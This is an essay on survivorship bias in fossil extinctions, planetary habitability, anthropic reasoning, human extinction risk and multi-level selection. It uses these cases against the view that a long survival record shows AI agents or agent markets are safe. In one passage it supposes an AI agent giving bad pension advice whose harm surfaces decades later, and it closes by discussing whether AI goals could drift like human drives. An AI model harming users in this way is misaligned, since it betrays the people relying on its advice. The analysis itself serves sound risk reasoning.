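Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* how much of the advantage of old marine genera comes from sorting alone. They used the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski's database, which records when each genus first and last appears. For each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, they took the genera alive just before the boundary and calculated what share of those that originated before a given date survived it. They repeated the calculation with earlier dates, which leave only the older genera, to get a survival curve for each boundary.

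Survival generally rises with age along these curves, but many of them jump at the dates of earlier major extinctions. A major extinction would cause some jump by changing the average age of the remaining genera, but average age changes much more gradually than survival does. Sorting would produce such jumps, since genera that had already survived a severe event would include fewer weak ones.

To test this, Tikhonov and colleagues simulated the fossil record. They gave each genus a random toughness that never changed. In each interval, they added as many new genera as Sepkoski had recorded, then removed as many as he had recorded dying out, starting with the least tough. With no adjustable parameters, this version accounted for 25 per cent of the variance in the survival curves. It overstated the safety of old genera, because any genus that had survived a severe event was certain to survive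 every milder one. At an event 256 million years ago, when 585 genera died out, the simulation removed none older than about 34 million years, but several older genera actually died out.

They therefore added luck. At each event the simulation multiplied every genus's toughness by a fresh random number and removed the genera with the lowest results. On a logarithmic scale, the chance that a genus dies out is

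P = Φ((q − x)/σ)

where x is its toughness, q is the severity of the event, σ is the spread of the luck, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Toughness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best fit put σ at 1.52, so luck varied about half as much again as toughness did. In an event with a severity of −1, an average genus has a 26 per cent chance of dying out. The chance is 50 per cent for a genus one standard deviation below average and 9 per cent for a genus one standard deviation above, which is close to the fragile and tough lineages in the example.

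With this single adjustable number, the model accounted for 64.3 per cent of the variance and usually came within six percentage points of the real survival rates. In about 57 per cent of the simulated extinctions, the genus was tough enough to survive the event but died out because of an unlucky random draw.

Tikhonov and colleagues then let toughness grow or shrink steadily with age. If genera became safer the longer they survived, this should have improved the model's fit, but it made almost no difference. The best-fitting rate of change was less than 0.001 standard deviations per million years in either direction. At that rate, a genus would need more than a billion years to gain one standard deviation of toughness, which is longer than animals have existed.

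In *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?*, a source for the 99 per cent figure, the palaeontologist David Raup came down mostly on the side of luck. By luck he meant both blind chance and what he called wanton extinction, in which certain traits help a species survive but have little to do with how well it was adapted to ordinary life. The model of Tikhonov and colleagues cannot separate the two, because it reduces everything that might protect a genus to one number. If an ice age and an acidic ocean kill different kinds of animal, the model has to treat much of the difference as luck. The 57 per cent therefore includes genera that died because they lacked a trait that had not mattered in earlier crises.

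Four extinction events did not fit the model's ranking of genera by toughness. They took place about 342, 282, 250 (part of the end-Permian crisis) and 245 million years ago. The events of 282 and 245 million years ago were quite mild, killing 12 and 14 per cent of genera, but they removed an unusually large number of very old ones. Tikhonov and colleagues suspect that surviving these events took a different kind of resilience from surviving most others. If so, an old genus's record of survival was a poor guide to whether it would survive them.

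One limit of the study is that it pools thousands of genera, so the totals might not show whether some became tougher while others weakened. More than a third of the variance also remains unexplained. Johnson's warning about curve-fitting applies too, although matching 84 uneven curves is a harder test of a model than matching a single smooth one. Although the study doesn't rule out that lineages become safer with age, it shows that the good survival of old genera is poor evidence for this, because sorting would produce nearly the same pattern.

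### The push of the past

Survivorship bias can also make a successful group's early history look more remarkable than it was. In the 1990s the biologist Sean Nee and colleagues pointed out that long-lasting groups have usually "got off to a flying start". Biologists call this the push of the past.

Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, worked through the case of a group that began with one species 500 million years ago and has 10,000 species today. They assumed an extinction rate of 0.5 per species per million years, which requires new species to form at a rate of about 0.5107. The difference between the two rates is 0.0107. After 500 million years, the average number of species per group should therefore be

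e^(0.0107 × 500) ≈ 210

This average is far below 10,000 because it includes the groups that die out. Half of all groups that start with these rates die out within about two million years, and only 2.1 per cent last for 500 million. The rest end with no species, so the survivors must average about 10,000 for the overall average to be 210.

The groups that last are mostly those that happened to branch quickly at the beginning, before a few early extinctions could wipe them out. Budd and Mann calculate that these groups should at first grow at about twice the rate at which species form, or roughly 1 per million years, which is almost a hundred times the long-run rate of 0.0107. In this model, every group has exactly the same rates of species formation and extinction throughout, so the survivors' early success comes from chance, though someone who studied only a surviving group might look for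 a special quality to explain it.

The effect grows with the extinction rate, because a group needs more luck to survive a more dangerous early period. A vigorous start followed by a long, steady history can therefore be a sign that most similar groups failed. Life on Earth also had a small beginning and a very long history, but no one can compare it with other beginnings that died out, and only life that lasted a long time could have produced observers.

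### How far to trust the survivors

A defender of premise 2 can accept nearly all of this and still reply, correctly, that sorting leaves tougher survivors. In the worked example, a lineage picked at random at the start has a 50 per cent chance of being tough, while a survivor picked at random after three crises has an 85 per cent chance. Someone choosing a lineage to rely on should therefore choose a survivor, whether it became tough or always was. Similarly, it would be sensible to prefer an AI agent that had answered users well for years to a new one, provided the older agent had not changed and was doing the same kind of work.

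However, this kind of safety has a limit. Each crisis that a lineage survives multiplies the odds that it is tough by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), so after eight crises more than 99 per cent of the survivors would be tough. They would still lose one in ten in every later crisis, because sorting can only pick out the best of the existing lineages. New variants might do better, but each would have to go through the same tests, and most changes to a working system are not improvements.

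The survivors have also been tested only by the crises that have already happened. Suppose that in the fourth crisis of the example, the traits that used to protect a lineage now harm it, so that tough lineages survive with probability 0.5 and fragile ones with probability 0.9. The original mixture would have had a 70 per cent chance of surviving such a crisis, just as it had in the first. The survivors of three ordinary crises would have only a 56 per cent chance, because sorting has removed most of the lineages that would now do well. A complete reversal is an extreme assumption, but the insects of the end-Permian seem to have gone through something like it. Similarly, an agent that has kept its coin balance through thousands of routine questions has shown that it can handle such questions, but its record gives much less reason to trust it with a question that nobody has asked before, or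 with a user who is trying to make it do harm.

Most of the lineages in the example die out before they can build up a long record of survival. Raising the average chance of survival from 70 to 84 per cent takes three crises, and by then 4,584 of the original 8,000 lineages have died out, including 1,084 of the tough ones.

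## What can be inferred from the fact that life and humanity are still here

Palaeontologists can correct for survivorship bias among lineages because extinct lineages also left fossils. This is harder for the biosphere and our own species, because nobody has found another planet that has or had life, and *Homo sapiens* has only one history to study. Under premise 2, the survival of both so far is a sign that they are safe.

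### Why observers always find an unbroken past

An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because people can observe only histories that produce observers. Every ancestor of everyone alive, back to the first cells, lived long enough to reproduce, and Earth never lost all its life. Observers would find this whether most living planets keep their life for four billion years or only one in a billion does, because planets that lose all their life have no observers left.

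Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security. They considered what would happen if some physical disaster typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years. Hardly any planet would keep its life for long, but the inhabitants of one that did would find a past much like ours.

### The anthropic shadow

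Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large this bias could be. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years of human evolution, and that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive on all of them. The other 500 have one, and humans survive on 50. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have humans, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The real risk is therefore 5.5 times as high as the survivors would estimate from their planets' histories.

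In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that observers survive it, the real risk exceeds the apparent one by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so on this view the past is no guide to events that nobody could survive. Ćirković and colleagues call the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow. They expect it to affect estimates for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because those estimates rely largely on traces left on Earth. It should matter less for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies.

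*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. It replaces death with a harmless change, so that each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly, so these people should estimate the risk from their historical record and ignore the colour of the sky.

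The eruption example shows the same cancellation. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 10 per cent. 500 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the calm ones have no eruption, so someone with no eruption in their past has a 64 per cent chance of living on a calm planet. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't change this figure, because it affects only the planets that had one. For people with an eruption in their past, the odds are five to one that their planet is dangerous, again whatever the value of Q, so long as anyone survives.

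A defender of the shadow can reply that we could never have observed our own absence, so we should take our existence for granted rather than count it as evidence of a low risk. The post's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player learned nothing from surviving, they would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But a player who keeps the gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, and one who switches has about one chance in 1,000. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended taking existence for granted, came to agree that it looked incoherent to do so when learning about a risk but not when acting on it.

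The anthropic shadow can still arise, but only if there are a great many inhabited planets and people think of themselves as a random draw only from observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. The post also cites a test from one of Bostrom's own books, that conclusions of this sort should be taken seriously only if they do not depend heavily on which observers one counts.

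The critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least for anyone who has to make decisions. Even so, some of the evidence about sterilising disasters does not depend on Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. Astronomers would notice such a collapse from the orbits of the other planets. The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or see its effects elsewhere.

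For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the typical time before destruction is τ, a region of space lasts for time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than five billion, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. This supports premise 2, but only for disasters that sterilise a planet and have nothing to do with human activity.

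### A hundred thousand random planets

A planet can also lose its life by overheating or freezing. The Sun heats Earth about 30 per cent more strongly now than when the planet was young, and if nothing else had changed, the oceans would either have been frozen then or be boiling now. Most Earth scientists think stabilising climate feedbacks prevented this. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) used a simulation to test whether luck also helped.

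His model follows only a planet's surface temperature, T, which changes at the rate

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

Here f(T) is the combined effect of all the planet's feedbacks at that temperature, and φ sets a slow drift, such as the effect of a brightening star. Tyrrell chose both at random. For each planet he marked between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60 °C and drew a random rate of warming or cooling at each. By chance, some planets cooled when they got slightly too warm and warmed when they got slightly too cold, which gave them a natural thermostat. He then added random shocks representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions. A typical history of three billion years contained about 12,000 small shocks, 220 medium ones, and two or three large ones averaging 32 degrees. A run failed as soon as the temperature left the habitable range.

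Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets 100 times each, with a new starting temperature and new shocks each time. About 9 per cent of the planets (8,710) stayed habitable for the full three billion years at least once, and only one did so every time. Planets stayed habitable in 1.45 per cent of the 10 million runs. A planet that stayed habitable in its first run had a 39 per cent chance of doing so in a second.

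That is about 27 times the average success rate, so a long habitable past is strong evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks. But it is still well below 50 per cent. Most of the planets that stayed habitable for three billion years would have failed if their asteroids and eruptions had come at different times. Premise 2 is right that survivors are better than average, but in this model they are still not safe.

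The 39 per cent is not an estimate for Earth. Tyrrell tried 37 variations of the model, with changes such as different habitable ranges or larger shocks, and the overall success rates differed greatly. But in every variation, the results fell between what pure luck and pure stability would have produced. He acknowledged that such a simple model must be unrealistic in some respects, and asked for independently designed models to check this finding.

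Dave Waltham, who wrote a book arguing that Earth has been lucky, told the magazine Eos in 2021 that the reasoning may seem circular, because Tyrrell put both luck and stability into the model and then found that neither was enough alone. The criticism is fair, because random shocks were always going to matter unless the stabilizing feedbacks were extremely strong. The simulation mainly shows that a mixture of luck and stability could explain Earth's history. Noah Planavsky of Yale University was more enthusiastic, and said that Earth scientists had hardly tried to think about the role of chance.

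### How far human survival limits the risk

The best case for trusting a record of survival comes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the age of our species to put an upper limit on the natural risk of human extinction. If the risk is a constant μ a year, any species, including ours, has a chance of e^(−μt) of surviving for t years.

The same expression gives the likelihood of any proposed rate, which is the probability that we would have survived this long at that rate. A rate near zero makes survival almost certain, so its likelihood is close to 1. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Over that period, a rate has a likelihood of one in ten when e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A likelihood of one in a million gives about 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is probably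 below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first figure to 1 in 870,000.

They then asked whether observer selection could have misled them. Early humans did not date fossils or study their own chances of extinction, and it may have taken a long time before anyone could. Suppose that the ability to do so arrives in a single chance step, with the same small probability each year. If this step is extremely slow compared with 200,000 years, the likelihood becomes

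(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

The limit of 1 in 87,000 then weakens to about 1 in 51,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. In this model, observer selection always changes each limit by less than a factor of two.

The shift is small because a high risk of extinction leaves little time for observers to appear. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years, and observers typically took a million years to appear, nearly all human species would die out before producing any. The few that produced observers would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average, so those observers would have a short past. Our past is 200 times as long, so a risk that high remains very unlikely even after allowing for the selection effect.

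The shift is larger in models where observers need several steps in sequence, or where the step becomes more likely over time. With three very slow steps, the same calculation weakens the 1 in 87,000 limit to about 1 in 30,000, and the stricter limit to about 1 in 9,400. Adding more steps weakens the limits further, because observers are then less likely to arrive early.

The extreme case is a model in which observers always take a fixed time, τ, to appear. No observer could exist before then, so surviving the first τ years is no evidence, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 would weaken to about 1 in 2,200.

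Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 485 million. If something that unlikely could happen, observers might just as well have appeared unusually early. There is also evidence that the timetable was flexible. Modern human behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa were doing similar things 164,000 years ago.

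Ćirković and colleagues mention a theory that the Toba eruption may have cut the human population to about 1,000, which would make our survival look very lucky. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. If the eruption had nearly wiped out humans, it would probably have done more damage to other great apes too.

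A nearly fixed timetable is harder to dismiss for the biosphere. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex life, and that humans could appear only after a series of slow environmental changes. If they are right, observers on a planet like ours would nearly always have billions of years of life behind them. Someone who takes our existence for granted would then learn very little from life's four billion years of survival, though someone who accepts the roulette argument could still count those years as evidence.

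Survival is therefore real evidence, and it is stronger for humanity than for the biosphere. But the limits it places on extinction risk apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen during our history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk they consider credible. Our 200,000 years of survival include only a few decades with nuclear weapons, and even fewer years with capable AI agents.

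### Whether selection can work on a whole planet

If selection had made Earth stable, the four billion years would be much better evidence for the forum author's view. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis comes close to this idea. It holds that living things help keep the planet's climate and chemistry suitable for life. The biologist Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that natural selection could not have produced such a system. Selection needs a population of competing variants, and Earth is not competing with other Earths. Within Earth's populations, a microbe that helps steady the climate shares the benefit with every microbe that doesn't, so it need not leave more descendants than they do.

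Lovelock and Andrew Watson replied with Daisyworld, a model planet with black daisies that warm their surroundings and white ones that cool them. When the planet gets too warm, the white daisies grow better and cool it, and when it gets too cold, the black ones spread and warm it. The temperature stays steady although no daisy is trying to control it. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) explains that this result depends on the temperatures at which the daisies grow best. If the white ones grew best at a lower temperature than the black ones, they would spread as the planet cooled and cool it further. Local selection could just as easily have produced daisies of that kind.

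Another proposal is sequential selection. Life disturbs the climate, much of it dies, and the survivors start again with a different arrangement, until an arrangement is stable enough to last. Some of Earth's great upheavals may fit this pattern. Boyle objects that this works only if some life survives every crash, which takes more luck each time. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each crash, a biosphere would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

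Doolittle has since become more sympathetic to Gaia. He now argues that selection can favour things that last, even if they never reproduce. His main example is the cycles in which microbes convert nutrients such as nitrogen from one chemical form to another. He compares a cycle to a song and the microbes to its singers. Species come and go, but others can take over their parts, and the cycle in turn supports whichever species keep it going. He has extended the idea to life as a whole. According to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (2025), he sees all living things as one lineage that outlasted its early rivals, much as one clone of cells can take over a laboratory culture.

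*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) models how one nutrient cycle could displace another. In the model, two species recycle a nutrient in two steps, while a rival route takes three steps and needs two further species. By-products of the first route slowly use up a chemical reservoir. Once it is gone, the climate changes abruptly, and the new climate suppresses a species that the rival route needs. The first route then takes over, even though selection within each species never favoured its members over their rivals. Doubling the gap between the fast pace of biology and the slow pace of climate prevented the takeover.

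One proposed example of persistence selection is the Great Oxidation Event, about 2.3 billion years ago. Microbes that released oxygen as waste changed the atmosphere and oceans, and left much of the planet uninhabitable for organisms that could not tolerate it. A rough estimate from the same source puts the chance of the necessary chain of events at about 1 in 20. If that is right, persistence selection would cause rare upheavals rather than steady improvement.

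Hermida and Okasha (2025) conclude in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* that these newer versions of Gaia still cannot overcome the main objections from evolutionary biology. Lenton (2025) is more hopeful in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*. He points to models in which a biosphere passes through increasingly stable states, and reorganisations become harder to trigger and therefore rarer. Tyrrell decided against Gaia in a book on the question. He recalls in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that this left him without an explanation for Earth's long habitability, which led him to consider luck.

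Even if Doolittle and Lenton are right, persistence selection would not fully support the forum author's premise 2, because a cycle can win by making the planet worse for everything else. In the simulation by Boyle and colleagues, the average level of the nutrient fell after the winning cycle took over, and they stress that selection can still favour organisms that eventually drive themselves, or the rest of the biosphere, extinct. A market of AI agents might likewise settle into a very durable state, but that would not make people who had relied on whatever it displaced any safer.

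### Small errors that stay local

Taleb and colleagues argue that nature's many small errors usually stay local. This argument does not require selection among planets, and observer selection is much less of a problem for it than for inferences from survival alone. When a species dies out on one island, biologists elsewhere can study what happened, so they can check how often local failures occur and how far they spread.

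The record is somewhat less reassuring than Taleb and colleagues suggest, because some of nature's changes did not stay local. The microbes that caused the Great Oxidation Event must have started as a small local population, but their waste eventually changed the whole atmosphere. Tyrrell notes that the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and later the spread of the first forests, set off extreme ice ages, and that some of Earth's global freezes may have come very close to ending all life. Such cases are extremely rare among trillions of mutations, but they show that a variant can succeed locally for a long time before its global effects appear, and that local competition does nothing to stop it in the meantime.

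### Earlier technologies that people feared

People also argue from a record of survival when they say AI is safe because earlier technologies turned out to be safe. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared fears about AI to the myth of Prometheus, who was punished for giving people fire. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates had worried about writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. The argument is that such fears are usually exaggerated, so fears about AI probably are too.

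But the list includes only technologies that proved safe enough to keep. People also worried about passenger airships, and they were right. Some pesticides and food additives turned out to be as harmful as their critics had said. If people had raised alarms about 100 technologies, a list of the false alarms would contain only safe technologies whether there were 90 of them or 10, so we can't tell from the list how often such fears are justified. For that, someone would have to count all the warnings, including the correct ones, and then decide which of the technologies AI most resembles.

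A better version of the argument is that many technologies started out dangerous and became safe as people learned from accidents. Engines, for example, used to set vehicles on fire much more often than they do now. But engineers reduced the fires with better designs, firewalls and extinguishers, and they could do so because each fire destroyed a limited number of vehicles and left people alive to investigate the cause. If AI becomes safe in the same way, it will be because people deliberately added controls and the early failures were small enough to learn from.

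## What survives when individuals do not

Life has lasted mostly because new living things replace the enormous numbers that die, so a species can do well while nearly all its members die young. People made engines safer in a different way, by preventing fires and protecting passengers from fires that still broke out. Premise 3 of the argument from four billion years is that what has lasted is the kind of thing whose safety matters to us. Whether that is true depends on whether we care about the species or about its members.

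### Robustness of what, against what

Biologists call a living system robust if it keeps working when disturbed. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, argued that to discuss robustness sensibly, people must first specify the trait and the disturbance they mean. The disturbance may be random noise inside the organism, a change in its surroundings or a change in its genes.

One example of robustness is the vulva of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. It develops from three cells in a row of six, and the other three can replace one of those cells if it is defective. In standard laboratory conditions, the cell pattern goes wrong in at most about one worm in a thousand. The worm also develops normally when either of two particular genes is broken, but it grows too much vulval tissue when both are.

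A simple formula for robustness averages over all the disturbances that a system might meet:

R = Σ ψ(p) D(p)

Here ψ(p) is the probability of disturbance p, and D(p) is the share of its normal function that the system keeps when p happens. Suppose a system copes perfectly with routine disturbances and fails completely under one rare kind. If the rare kind makes up one disturbance in 1,000, R is 0.999. If it becomes one in five, R drops to 0.8, although the system has not changed. Félix and Wagner note that robustness to frequent disturbances may matter more for adaptation than robustness to rare ones, so there is little reason to expect organisms to be ready for rare ones.

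Robustness also depends on the level being examined. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) surveys mechanisms ranging from the chemical stability of single molecules to the behaviour of whole organisms. There are further levels above the organism, and each can survive the loss of nearly everything at the level below.

| Level | What has to continue | What it can lose |
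|---|---|---|
| Gene | Copies of a DNA sequence | Any body that has already passed it on |
| Organism | One body | Many of its cells |
| Population | A breeding group | Most of its members |
| Species | At least one population | All the other populations |
| Larger branch | At least one species | All the other species |
| Biosphere | Some living things | Almost every branch |

An organism or deployed AI system has individual-level robustness if it can keep working under stress. A line of descent has lineage-level robustness if it can continue even when most of its members die. Life's four billion years on Earth are evidence of lineage-level robustness.

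### How lineages outlast their members

Atlantic cod are an extreme case. According to NOAA Fisheries, a large female can produce 3 to 9 million eggs when she spawns. If a female laid only 5 million in her life and the population stayed level, about two of them would become adults, or one in 2.5 million. Hill, Sleboda and Millar report in *Youth in the study of comparative physiology* (2020) that half of all cod hatchlings die within 5 to 10 days. For one of the measurements behind this figure, researchers released millions of genetically marked larvae into a nearly landlocked Norwegian fjord and tracked their survival.

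Hill and colleagues looked at wild animals from most major groups and found that, almost without exception, more than half die before they can reproduce. About 13 in 100 great tits reach adulthood, and about 1 in 200 spruce budworms. Before modern living conditions, about 47 in 100 humans did. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, which is good evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low, but Hill and colleagues estimate that in about 9,045 of our species' roughly 9,090 generations, at least half of all people died before adulthood.

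Bacteria offer a case that is simple enough to work through in numbers. When an antibiotic kills a population of genetically identical cells, a few often survive without being resistant to the drug. Biologists call them persisters. Balaban, Helaine and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence*, model the population as two groups that die at different speeds. If α is the share of persisters, the share of all cells still alive after time t is

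S = (1 − α)e^(−kt) + αe^(−jt)

where k is the rate at which the drug kills ordinary cells and j is the much lower rate for persisters. Suppose that a billion cells include 1,000 persisters, and that the drug kills 99 per cent of the ordinary cells every hour but none of the persisters. About 10 million ordinary cells are left after one hour, 100,000 after two and 1,000 after three. After six hours almost certainly only the persisters remain, so the drug has killed 99.9999 per cent of the population.

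The thousand survivors need about 20 doublings to become a billion again. *E. coli* in a rich medium can double more than twice an hour, so this could take as little as nine hours. Balaban and colleagues point out that the regrown population is as susceptible as the original. A second or third dose would therefore kill about 99.9999 per cent again. The population can survive repeated treatment, and the patient's infection can return each time, even though a cell picked at random at the start of a dose has only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it.

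The proportion of survivors in the example is at the low end of the typical range, which *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival* (Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) gives as one in a million to one in a thousand. The usual explanation is that persisters were dormant before the drug arrived, since most antibiotics work poorly on cells that are not growing. Umetani and colleagues filmed more than a million *E. coli* cells and found that this is often wrong. Of about 380,000 cells from a growing culture, six survived the antibiotic ampicillin, and all six had been dividing about as fast as the cells that died. But most of the ampicillin survivors from starved cultures had not been growing.

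Sometimes a population has no persisters. *A link between aging and persistence* describes an experiment in which ampicillin killed an entire population of *E. coli* that had settled into steady growth. When the researchers gave the drug before growth had settled, about 1.2 per cent of the cells survived. The lineage could survive the drug only while some of its cells differed from the rest in a way that protected them.

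Desert plants spread their risk over time by leaving some of their seeds dormant. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, modelled ten species with 30 years of data. When plants are too sparse to compete, the number of seeds changes each year by a factor of

gKs₁ + (1 − g)s₂

Here g is the share of seeds that germinate, K is the number of new seeds that each germinated seed produces, s₁ is the chance that a new seed survives until the next autumn, and s₂ is the same chance for a dormant seed. Suppose that Ks₁ is 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and that s₂ is 0.5. If every seed germinates, the plants multiply tenfold in each wet year and die out in the first dry one. If half of them germinate, the number of seeds grows by a factor of 5.25 in a wet year and falls to a quarter in a dry one.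 With equal numbers of wet and dry years, the number of seeds then grows by an average of about 15 per cent a year.

Biologists call this bet-hedging because it lowers the plants' average success but makes that success vary less. The model of Cuello and colleagues accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in how many seeds actually germinate. The University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory also reports that species whose success varies more from year to year keep a larger share of their seeds dormant. Most individual seeds still die, with only 10 to 21 per cent of new seeds surviving until the next autumn. In the desert daisy *Monoptilon*, only 27 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year.

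### Harms that selection neglects

A defender of premise 3 could reply that selection also produces very reliable individuals, and the worms support this. But selection has to continue to maintain that reliability. In the wild, it does so because worms with defects in the vulva leave fewer offspring. Félix and Wagner describe lines of worms in which researchers picked one or two parents at random in each generation, which left little room for selection. After 400 generations, most lines made more mistakes in forming the vulva than the original strain did.

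Selection is much weaker against harms that come late in life. The biologist Peter Medawar saw this in Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disease of the nervous system. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* explains that the gene persists because the disease usually strikes during or after the years in which people have children. By then, many carriers have already passed it on.

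Medawar extended the idea to ageing with a thought experiment, which *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* describes. In it, animals never age and can reproduce for ever, but they still die from accidents, predators, hunger and disease. If 20 per cent die each year, about 11 per cent reach age 10 and just over 1 per cent reach 20. A mutation that kills every carrier at 20 therefore reduces its carriers' average lifetime reproduction by only about 1.2 per cent.

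George Williams added that the same gene can help early in life and do harm later. If the mutation also raises fertility by 2 per cent, its carriers leave about 0.8 per cent more offspring overall, so it spreads even though it kills every carrier that lives to 20. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* points out that selection favours early benefits even more strongly in a growing population, because late offspring make up a smaller share of the total.

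Biologists still disagree about parts of this account. According to *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves*, Annette Baudisch showed that selection doesn't have to weaken with age, and that the classic result rests on restrictive assumptions about mutations. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* notes that several organisms don't seem to age at all. Selection can evidently maintain a body for a very long time, but it often doesn't.

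A market that pays AI agents soon after they answer could similarly miss harms that appear later. An agent that gives bad pension advice might earn its coins the same day, while the customer discovers the loss twenty years later. By then the agent may have been copied many times.

### The good of the species

Most biologists reject the idea that individuals die young or grow old for the good of their species. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an online essay by Jake Cannell, showed why with an example of two genes. Carriers of gene A leave slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of A makes all members of the species leave slightly fewer. Gene B does the reverse. A spreads until every individual has it, and B disappears, even if this drives the species extinct.

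Suppose individuals with trait A always leave 10 per cent more offspring than those without it, but everyone's reproduction falls as A spreads, by up to 40 per cent. Individuals with A have the advantage at every stage, yet once everyone has it, each leaves only 66 per cent as many offspring as before A appeared (1.1 times 0.6). In the extreme case, which biologists call evolutionary suicide, a trait that selection favours kills off the whole population.

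Selection can also act among groups, and this sometimes outweighs selection within them. Suppose one group of 100 animals has 80 cooperators and another group of 100 has 20. In the first group, each cooperator leaves 1.8 offspring and each cheat leaves 2. In the second, which has less cooperation to benefit from, they leave 0.6 and 0.8. Cheats do better in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls from 80 to 78 per cent in the first and from 20 to 16 per cent in the second. But the first group grows to 184 while the second shrinks to 76, so cooperators rise from 50 to 60 per cent of all the animals. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming and differing from one another. Otherwise, cheats slowly take over within each group.

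In the discussion under the essay, Cannell argued that selection works at many levels at once. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves at the expense of the body that carries them, and bodies have evolved defences against them. Limited interbreeding between local populations also slows the spread of harmful genes. Another commenter added that some species have always left more descendant species than others. The person who gave the gene example accepted that selection among species exists but replied that the vast majority of selection happens within them. This seems right for most traits, since a species usually lasts for many thousands of generations and selection within it can act in every one.

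Even strong selection among groups protects individuals only if harm to them puts the group at a disadvantage. A group that easily replaces the members it loses can outgrow one that works to prevent losses.

### Whether evolution "solved alignment"

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Researchers who worry about it often use human evolution as a warning. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Similarly, an AI system trained for one goal might pursue another once its abilities or surroundings change.

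Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. He argued that if success means the number of copies of human genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. Evolution gave us several overlapping drives that lead to children. Each of them fails in many people, but he called this "completely irrelevant at the species level". He also argued that if high intelligence usually stopped a species from reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other clever species that died out, and they haven't.

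The absence of ruins left by other species is valid but limited evidence. Only one species has built cities, and Cannell acknowledged that we would not be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had failed. Neanderthals and other human species did die out, but probably not because their intelligence led them to stop having children.

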